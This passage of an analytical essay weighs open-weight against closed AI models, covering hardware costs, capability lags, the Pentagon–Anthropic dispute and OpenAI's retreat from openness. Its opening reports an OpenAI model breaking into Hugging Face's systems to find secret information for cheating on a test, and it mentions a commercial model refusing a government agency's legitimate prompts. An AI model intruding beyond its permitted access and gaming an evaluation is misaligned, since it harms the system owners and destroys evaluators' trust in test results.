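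OpenAI later disclosed that the intruder was one of its own models, which had broken in to find secret information that would help it cheat on a test. OpenAI also confirmed that Hugging Face was already using open models to contain and reconstruct the attack when OpenAI's staff got in touch. OpenAI had little reason to make open models look good, so its confirmation is useful corroboration.

Holding the weights gave Hugging Face a practical advantage here. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that they let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". A place in one of the trusted-access programmes might also have helped, but a company under attack cannot wait for its application to be approved. Hugging Face also said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The lack of filters that helped its investigators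 would also help attackers.

The breach supports the premise that weights give their holder control, but only loosely supports the threat premise. The models refused because the providers' filters were too crude, not because a government ordered it or the providers wanted to harm Hugging Face. Official pressure may have made matters worse, since the classifier Anthropic added to get Fable back online blocks more legitimate work, but nobody has shown that this classifier blocked the investigation. Hugging Face also had powerful servers and staff who knew how to use them. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether smaller victims could manage with a smaller model.

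### What the government can do about a downloaded model

Nobody tried to withdraw GLM-5.2, so these events do not test the permanence premise directly. But they show how much the June order depended on Anthropic's sole control of the models. If thousands of people had already downloaded Fable's weights, their copies would have kept working even if Lutnick had sent the same letter and Anthropic had obeyed it.

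The law also treats weights differently before and after publication. According to Harvard Law Review, access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology, so the government has a better case for stopping a developer from giving foreigners the weights than for stopping it from answering their prompts. But the export regulations exempt software that has already spread widely, so a government that wants to use these powers against an open model has good reason to act before the developer publishes it. NTIA reached the same conclusion on practical grounds in 2024. GLM-5.2's developer is in China, where a letter from Lutnick would have much less effect than it did in San Francisco.

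The government has other ways to make a published model harder to use. People without suitable hardware have to rent GLM-5.2 from a hosting company, and the government can issue an order to an American host as easily as it did to Anthropic. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the Commerce Department has considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, which would restrict dealings with them by companies that don't have a licence. The department could also limit chip sales. A person with a copy and a good enough machine would keep a working model despite these measures, but might never get a better one.

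In June the government did not go nearly that far. Legion LegalTech's employees in Canada could have kept working with a downloaded model after Fable 5 went offline. They could also have switched to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic never turned off.

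## Running Kimi K3 at home and in a data centre

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, while Washington was disputing whether to ban such releases. It was the strongest open-weight model yet, and by most measures it is close to the best closed models. The parity premise also depends on whether citizens can run it, and a machine that can hold it costs about as much as a new car.

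### How good K3 is, and on what terms

In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot conceded that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, agreed, ranking K3 third on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. K3 scored 57, about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, scored 51.

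The gap between K3 and the models Fable 5 and Sol depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete command-line tasks, Moonshot AI reported 88.3 for K3, 88.0 for Fable 5 and 88.8 for Sol. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, K3 scored 23.4, Fable 5 28.6 and Sol 32.3. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November paper on another family of open models, also found the main gap in expert-level scientific reasoning.

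K3 beat Fable by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming jobs, but Fable fell back on a weaker model for 35 percent of the tasks. The comparison is fair for members of the public, who can only buy Fable with its filters on. It is a weaker guide to how K3 would compare with Mythos 5, the version Anthropic reserves for selected organisations.

The licence lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and sell copies of K3 without paying Moonshot AI, but it sets two conditions for large businesses. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". A company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to use K3 commercially. Neither condition applies to internal use, so a newspaper, a union or a tax ministry can run K3 on its own machines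 without asking Moonshot.

The condition on hosting companies affects everyone who can't run K3 themselves. The blog Interconnected called the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven companies were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on release day. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens (words or word fragments) read and $15 per million written. Customers can switch hosts, as the advocates promise, but most hosts need Moonshot's agreement, and at launch they were hardly competing on price. Artificial Analysis put K3's cost at $0.94 per task, close to Sol's $1.04 and about three times GLM-5.2's $0.32.

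### What it takes to run a copy

A model has to fit in fast memory, and the space it needs is roughly:

*memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8*

Speed depends on how fast the machine can read that memory. For each token it writes, the processor has to read every weight that the token uses, and on home machines the reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The ceiling is therefore:

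*tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

A model with 27 billion weights, the size of Google's largest Gemma 3, needs 13.5 GB at 4 bits per weight. That fits on a laptop with 24 GB of memory and leaves room for the conversation. The model uses all its weights for every token, so the laptop must read all 13.5 GB from memory each time. A good laptop can read about 273 GB a second, the same as Nvidia's small DGX Spark desktop machine, so it can write at most 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card reads memory more than six times as fast. Epoch AI, a research group, priced the card at under $2,500 in August 2025.

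K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them, less than 4 percent, for each token. In 92 of its 93 layers, most of the weights sit in 896 separate blocks, called experts, and the model selects 16 of these for each token. The 104 billion also includes the weights that every token passes through.

At 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes (1,400 GB), but the download is 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot compressed only the experts to 4 bits and did not compress parts such as the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. The compressed weights also need a scaling factor for every group of 32.

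This choice adds little to K3's size but makes it much slower. The experts that a token uses contain about 49 billion weights, which take up 26 GB. The other 55 billion weights used for each token take two bytes each, or 110 GB. The machine therefore reads about 136 GB per token, compared with 52 GB if every weight took 4 bits. K3 has a hundred times as many weights as the laptop model, and the machine running it reads ten times as much data per token.

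Four of Apple's Mac Studios with 512 GB each can hold all of Kimi K3. Willison gives the bandwidth of their M3 Ultra chip as 819 GB a second, so the four together can read about 3,300 GB a second, which limits them to 24 tokens a second. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, reports about 14.7 tokens a second from such a cluster. The machines presumably lose some time exchanging results over their cables. The cluster took about four hours to build a web application, compared with roughly 15 minutes for the faster alternative.

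A slightly smaller Mac cluster, with 1.5 terabytes of memory, cost just under $40,000 in December 2025 (Geerling 2025, *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*). Its owner gets privacy and a copy of the model that nobody can switch off, but would not save money. Running day and night at 14.7 tokens a second, the cluster would generate 1.27 million tokens a day, which a hosting company sells for $19. It would take almost six years to generate $40,000 worth of tokens, and the owner would also have paid for the electricity.

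Cheaper machines are slower. In the forum thread *cpu + ram, no gpu*, a hobbyist estimated that a second-hand server with 3 terabytes of ordinary memory would cost about $10,000. Together, its processors can read at most about 500 GB of memory a second, so it would generate fewer than four tokens a second.

Heavier compression makes K3 smaller and less accurate. According to *Kimi K3*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that compresses models, the smallest version needs 610 GB of memory and picks the same next token as the full model 79 percent of the time. A version that needs 880 GB matches it 90 percent of the time. Many of the differences will be harmless, such as a synonym, but one wrong token in a long program can spoil the code that follows. Even the smallest version is too big for a single 512 GB Mac.

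Hobbyists have also found a way to run models that don't fit in memory, by fetching the experts for each token from disk. Willison reported in March that someone had run Kimi K2.5, a predecessor with a trillion weights, on a MacBook with 96 GB of memory, and that someone else had run a 397-billion-weight Qwen model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second. K3 would need up to 26 GB of experts for each token, and a fast laptop disk reads about 7 GB a second. Even if everything else fitted in memory, a 500-token answer could take half an hour, plus the time K3 takes to write out its reasoning, which it always does before answering.

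Hardware is only part of the difficulty. In the survey behind Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27 percent of 1,411 developers named infrastructure or compute costs as a challenge with open models, but almost as many named maintenance, or the complexity of deploying and hosting them. A tenants' association would presumably find the work harder than these developers do.

### One copy at home, three million in a data centre

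A data centre produces many more tokens per chip than a household does, because it serves many people at once. A Mac cluster with one user reads 136 GB of weights to write a single token. A busy server can write a token for each of several dozen users after reading the shared parts of the model once. It saves less reading on the experts, because different tokens need different ones. Each conversation also needs its own memory, which LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) puts at about 27 KB per token, so a conversation about a 100,000-token case file takes up 2.7 GB.

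Operators can also set up a server to prioritise speed. LMSYS, which develops software for serving models, got 113 tokens a second for a single user, and 423 after adding a small model that predicts several tokens ahead for K3 to check in one pass.

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* reports that each AMD accelerator produces 1,622 tokens a second when serving many users at 50 tokens a second each. That is enough for about 32 copies of K3 running at once on each accelerator, counting each conversation or agent at that speed as one copy. SemiAnalysis put the cost for a very large cloud company at $0.26 per million tokens, which works out at about $1.50 per accelerator per hour. Smaller customers pay more.

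| Who runs K3 | Hardware | Approximate cost | Copies at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A household | Four Mac Studios | Over $40,000 to buy | Less than a third of one |
| A small organisation renting a server | 8 accelerators | $12 an hour | 260 |
| A group of 5,000 people | 64 accelerators | $850,000 a year | 2,100 |
| A large AI company | 100,000 accelerators | $1.3 billion a year | 3.2 million |

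The last three numbers of copies are probably too high, because SemiAnalysis may have counted the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. The same error would affect all three, so the ratios between them should still be correct.

Renting looks far better than buying. An investigative newspaper that needs K3 for a weekend could rent 260 copies for less than $600 at these rates, or a few thousand dollars at ordinary ones. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for running K3 efficiently, and a cooperative of 5,000 members could rent 64 for $170 a year each, or about $43 a month each at three times the price. The cooperative's revenue would also be well below the level at which Moonshot's licence requires a separate agreement.

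Both arrangements give up some of the independence that open weights promise, because the owner of the rented machines or the government could shut them down. People who buy access from a hosting company also can't easily tell whether the company has compressed the model to save money. In August, Artificial Analysis began measuring how much of an open model's accuracy each host preserves.

The company in the last row has about 1,500 times as many accelerators as the cooperative, and can write about 11 million times as many tokens as the household. It can't use them all against one opponent, because most of its accelerators are serving customers. Even developers can run short of compute. Moonshot did when K3 came out, and had to pause new subscriptions, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing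 much faster than supply. But the company could spare 1 percent of its accelerators for a week, which would give it 32,000 copies, about 15 times as many as the whole cooperative has.

How much this matters depends on the deadline. MindStudio's cluster read prompts at about 238 tokens a second. At 700 tokens a page, it could read a 10,000-page bundle of documents for a resident suing the company in just over eight hours, which is fast enough if the hearing is next month. If the company files another 50,000 pages the day before the hearing, the cluster will need 41 hours to read them and won't finish in time.

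### What a four-month lag means

Mozilla estimated that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, using tests by the evaluation group METR. METR rates a model by the longest tasks it can finish half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Mozilla estimated that this length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag is 0.8 doublings (4.4 ÷ 5.5), so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^0.8 = 1.74).

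Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, could handle tasks of about 12 hours. An open model with the usual lag would have managed about seven. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model is good enough for jobs under eight hours. That is too generous, because a model fails half the time on tasks at the limit of its range.

The same lag leaves a wider gap in ability when progress speeds up. If closed models' task length doubled every 2.75 months, a lag of 4.4 months would be 1.6 doublings and the ratio would be about 3.0, so an open model would manage four hours when the closed one managed 12. Advocates who point out that the lag has stayed at a few months are right, but the gap in ability can still be growing.

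Mozilla also found that open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed models'. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla calls its computation a simplified reproduction, and Epoch AI measured a growing gap. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on Epoch's general index of ability, up from three months in October 2025. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to be in "perpetual catch-up" and warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities are behind.

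Epoch's later figures support that warning. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. In September, the lag was about 7 months on a visual reasoning test that used photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a lag of 4 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

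*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures these lags from the date a closed model first reached a given score to the release of an open model that matched it. GLM-5.2, for example, came out 3.4 months after GPT-5.4, which it matched. The lag doesn't show how far an open model is behind the best model on sale. By the time GLM-5.2 came out, Fable 5 had scored 60 on the same index, nine points higher.

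These figures are for the best open models, which hardly anyone can run at home. In August 2025, Epoch estimated that models that fit on one gaming card lag closed models by 6 to 12 months. At Mozilla's rate of doubling, that lag would mean closed models can handle tasks 2.1 to 4.5 times as long. Epoch said the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Mozilla found that the best score on a single graphics card was 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, while the best on a single server was 10 points below.

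In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. Osman is a local AI enthusiast, but if the prediction is right, home users will get that level of ability nearly two years after paying customers got it with GPT-5.4.

Institutions may be further ahead than these comparisons suggest, because laboratories hold models they haven't released. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find weaknesses in internet cryptography, so a lag measured from public releases would have missed the models that mattered most in that case. Developers of open models also hold models back, but Moonshot released K3's weights only 11 days after putting the model on sale.

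### Good enough, or second best

For most of what citizens want from AI, a lag of a few months hardly matters. If K3 could translate a letter from the immigration office, check a benefits decision against the rules or search leaked invoices in July, it can still do so after a rival releases a better model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, analysts at SemiAnalysis, wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Even the 27-billion-weight model on a laptop is adequate for much of this work.

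In a contest, the result depends on who has the better model. Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, which means it would win about 63 percent of direct comparisons. That is a modest edge in a single dispute between a tenant and a landlord, but a landlord using Fable against tenants using K3 would win about 630 of a thousand such disputes if only the quality of the model mattered. K3 was also slower, taking about 2.5 times as long per task as Fable in a test of long knowledge work by Artificial Analysis.

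The difference is probably greatest in computer security, where one missed flaw can be enough to let an attacker in. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3, then the best open model in this field, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A newspaper could use the same model to look for holes in its own systems, but an intelligence service with a model six months ahead might find one that GLM-5.3 had missed. The newspaper would be safer with the stronger model, if the model's provider and the government allowed it access.

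## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and what states do with open weights

An intelligence service can download Kimi K3 as easily as a newspaper can. The best evidence against the asymmetry premise, which holds that open release helps citizens more than states, is a dispute that became public in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic could set these conditions because the Pentagon needed its agreement, and a developer that has published its weights has much less to bargain with.

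### Two limits in a contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Judge Rita Lin's ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), gives the fullest account of what followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which had always been in the military's terms. By January 2026 those terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations.

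The Pentagon then extended the demand to every supplier. In a strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to include "any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

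Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would not have stopped the military from doing anything it wanted to do. But Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either issue, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026).

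The two sides probably meant different things by surveillance. Amodei was worried about legal surveillance. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of each person's life for the whole population at once. A promise to obey the law doesn't rule that out. Neither does a presidential memorandum of 6 June, which, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, bans using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens.

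Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them.

The Pentagon reasonably objected that a supplier should not decide how an elected government fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, likewise objected to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses". The objection is persuasive for a battle, where nobody has time for a phone call, but much less so for domestic surveillance, which is seldom so urgent and where the people being watched are the voters who are supposed to hold the government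 to account.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans. The law behind the designation concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and Lin saw little sign that officials believed Anthropic was one. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". The government would probably appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's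 Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

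On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own work.

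### How much control Anthropic had

Lin's ruling also shows that once Anthropic had delivered Claude to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, the company could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude. In these respects, a copy of Claude Gov in service was already much like a downloaded open-weight model.

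Anthropic's main leverage was over the next model. Hegseth wrote in his memo that the military "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" and asked for new ones to be in use within 30 days of public release. A supplier can therefore do some damage by withholding new models, even if the old copy keeps working. Open weights would weaken that leverage, because the best open models are only a few months behind.

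A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which is closer to what Katsas feared. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into this problem by accident in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency had to wait for Anthropic and its partners to fix it. An agency with an open model's weights could have removed the refusals by fine-tuning, without telling anybody.

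### What the refusal achieved

The Pentagon soon found other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said the contract also ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

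Many of OpenAI's users and employees were unhappy too, and within days Altman admitted that the announcement had looked opportunistic and sloppy. OpenAI and the Pentagon added contract language barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. Altman also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the service without a further change to the contract. The amendment's wording covered much of what had worried Amodei, but the meaning of "intentional" is open to dispute, and the public cannot check whether the Pentagon complies.

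By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reports that in September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic survived, but a smaller company that saw what happened would probably sign an agreement.

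An advocate of open weights can fairly say that relying on one company's conscience is a poor way to protect anyone. Americans were depending on Anthropic, which had already given up most of its restrictions and could have given up the last two. People in other countries were not covered, since Anthropic supports the use of its models for lawful foreign intelligence. If the danger is that the government can legally buy everyone's location history, a law against buying it would protect people whichever model the government used.

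Still, Anthropic's refusal made the Pentagon's demands public, which open weights could not have done. The Pentagon needed Anthropic's agreement, and when Anthropic refused, the dispute went to court, where the emails became evidence and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor. If the Pentagon had downloaded an equally good model with a permissive licence, there would have been no negotiation, and the public might have learned nothing. The refusal also led OpenAI to seek limits that the Pentagon might not otherwise have accepted.

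### A licence against an army

A developer of open weights can restrict military use in the licence, as Meta did with Llama 2, whose terms banned military, warfare and espionage uses. But in June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body, published a paper on ChatBIT, a model they had built by fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight version of Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They meant it to gather intelligence and help with operational decisions. Another Chinese paper from the same period described using Llama to help police process data and make decisions.

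When Reuters reported on the papers that November, Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its rules. Meta could do little else, because the file was already in China and a Chinese court was unlikely to make the army give it up.

The papers are good evidence that military researchers experimented with Llama, but weak evidence that it made the Chinese army stronger. They do not show that the army ever put ChatBIT into service. ChatBIT's makers claimed that it beat some models that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. A model with 13 billion weights was also small and rather old by 2024.

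Suing the US government would not be much easier. A copyright owner can claim money from the federal government for unauthorised use, but US courts cannot order the government to stop. The owner would also have to find out about the use first, which is unlikely if it is classified. Many newer developers don't try to restrict who uses their models. GLM-5.2's MIT licence permits military use, and so does the Apache licence that OpenAI chose for gpt-oss. Free-software advocates would approve, because Stallman's "any purpose" includes military use.

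On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta made an exception for its own government, allowing US agencies and contractors working on national security to use Llama. The contractors included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton. The same day Scale AI, a data company, announced Defense Llama, a version fine-tuned for tasks such as planning military operations. Meta later extended the permission to several allied countries, which left the ban applying mainly to armies that had little reason to obey it.

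China's armed forces also have strong domestic models to choose from. A Reuters investigation in October 2025 found a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. A tender shows what an army wants to buy, not how well it works. Still, the shift away from Llama suggests that an American developer who withholds weights can only delay the Chinese army's access to strong models.

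### Surveillance tools in the companies' threat reports

OpenAI has published some of the best evidence that people build surveillance tools on open weights. In a February 2025 threat report, it described a group of accounts, probably based in China, that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a monitoring tool. The tool was supposed to search X, Facebook, YouTube, Telegram and other sites for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to protest abroad, and pass what it found to the Chinese authorities. It appeared to run on other companies' models, including a version of Llama. OpenAI banned the accounts but could not confirm that the authorities had received anything from the tool.

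OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT, a closed model, refused. The same user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The user's documents described a much larger effort to harass and silence critics, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local machines.

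OpenAI sells closed models, so it has an interest in publicising what people do with open ones. It also learned about both operations only because someone involved used ChatGPT as well. An agency that used only downloaded models would never appear in such a report, so these reports can't show how common the tools are. They also don't show how much the models added to what governments could already do. Governments monitored critics abroad long before language models existed, and under NTIA's marginal-risk test only the improvement should count against open weights.

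States misuse closed models too. Amodei says the Chinese Communist Party sponsored cyberattacks that tried to abuse Claude, and that Anthropic shut them down. Anthropic could not have done so if the attackers had held the weights.

### When equal access narrows the gap

Suppose a police department has 100 machines for running AI and a residents' group has one. With old software, each machine can read 10 pages of records an hour. With a strong new model it can read 50. Each side's capacity is then:

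*pages per hour = pages per machine per hour × number of machines*

If a developer publishes the new model's weights, the police can read 5,000 pages an hour and the residents 50, the same 100 to 1 ratio as their machines. Whether release narrows the gap depends on who could use the model before. In the last row of the table, the residents already rent the model from a closed provider that refuses to serve the police, and they read as many pages an hour with it as they would on their own machine.

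| Who had the model before release | Police, pages an hour | Residents, pages an hour | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the police | 5,000 | 10 | 500 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Neither | 1,000 | 10 | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Only the residents | 1,000 | 50 | 20 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

Equal access to the better model narrows the gap if only the institution had it before, and widens the gap if only the citizens did. If neither had it, the ratio stays the same but the absolute difference grows fivefold, from 990 pages an hour to 4,950.

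The absolute amount often matters more than the ratio. Say the town has 40,000 people and each generates one page of records a day. With the old software, the police could read 24,000 pages a day, so they had to choose whom to watch. With the new model they can read 120,000, enough to read everyone's page three times. The new model also helps residents oppose the council. If the council publishes a 400-page budget the evening before a vote, the residents' machine can now read it in eight hours instead of 40.

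Two changes to the example favour the residents. If the police only have 1,000 pages an hour worth reading, they can't use the new model's extra capacity, and nearly all the benefit goes to the residents. If 200 households each have a machine and can coordinate, together they can read 10,000 pages an hour, twice as many as the police. But states also have databases and powers of arrest, which citizens don't get by downloading a model.

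The Pentagon closely matches the first row. It has agreements with eight AI companies, and Hegseth's memo promises "substantial resources" for more compute, so another open-weight release probably adds little to what it can do. An advocate who mainly fears the US federal government can therefore make a decent case that open weights narrow the gap between the government and citizens, though the gap remains very wide.

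The case for open weights is weaker against governments that the best providers won't serve. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A Chinese dissident in Paris can already pay for Claude, while the officials who monitor exiles are not supposed to have it. An open model as good as Claude would give the dissident more privacy and a copy that nobody could withdraw, but it would also give those officials a capability Anthropic had tried to deny them.

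## OpenAI and Meta, which promised openness and pulled back

A dissident can download a strong model only if someone has paid to train it and then given it away, which no law requires. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that meant to share its work with the world, and Meta was for years the leading American publisher of open weights. Both later kept their best models closed but have since published some weights again, so their records are a good test of the supply premise.

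### OpenAI's founding argument

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 with a statement that AI should serve the will of individual people and, "in the spirit of liberty", be shared among everyone. The version now on its website reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). A copy published on launch day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) has "as is possible safely" instead of "as possible", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The founders had therefore left room from the start to limit distribution on safety grounds. They also promised less about publication than people tend to remember, saying that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents.

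Sam Altman and Elon Musk, OpenAI's two chairmen, went further in an interview with Steven Levy. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, and said everyone, not just Google, would be able to use it. Levy asked whether that would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good, so many AIs would restrain the occasional villain, but nothing could restrain a single AI far stronger than the rest. Musk called giving AI to as many people as possible "the best defense against the misuse of AI" (Greenspun, 2023, *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*).

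Howard's 2023 argument is much the same. It depends on the parity premise, because many weak AIs would not restrain a strong one. Altman also told Levy that people who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share their versions, so the founders' offer was closer to the X Window System's permissive license than to copyleft.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined a race between two developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape human control and destroy humanity, and will test a system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Amoral is faster, and the best hope is that the ablest researchers join Good and build up a lead. But if Good publishes everything, Amoral can download it and switch the machine on while Good is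 still testing. Alexander concluded that under full openness, the most careless person in the world determines how quickly AI is put to use.

This argument assumes that there will be a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from the level of a cow to far beyond humans in weeks, and that such an AI would be difficult to control. Alexander granted that if progress were slow, many developers would end up with roughly equal AIs, and OpenAI's plan would make the most sense. So far the world looks more like the slow case. Progress has been fast, but it has taken years, and the best open models are only months behind the closed ones. Still, Alexander's argument gets stronger if progress speeds up.

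Alexander was less convincing about power. He pointed out that Microsoft once dominated computing and then lost ground to Apple and Google, and that the government tends to break up or regulate a company that gets too strong. That is a fair reply to the monopoly claim, but it doesn't answer the capture claim, because it relies on the state being even more powerful than the company.

Hibbard (2016) answered Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* by pointing to how much computing the first human-level AI would require. If only a few organisations can afford the computers, a reckless amateur who downloads the plans can't compete to build it, and neither can an ordinary citizen.

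### "Less open"

On 2 January 2016 someone emailed Alexander's essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied within the hour, in an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email five minutes later.

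OpenAI was then three weeks old, and Altman had already planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of anything that might endanger humanity. In March, Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, drafted a reply to a Wired fact-checker saying that giving away research might not be the best approach in the longer term. So the founders had not exactly planned to publish everything forever. But Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, and readers of that interview would not have guessed how soon the founders expected to stop sharing everything.

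A model that runs only on OpenAI's servers could meet Sutskever's definition, and ChatGPT arguably does. But the public could lose access to such a model, just as Anthropic's customers lost Fable.

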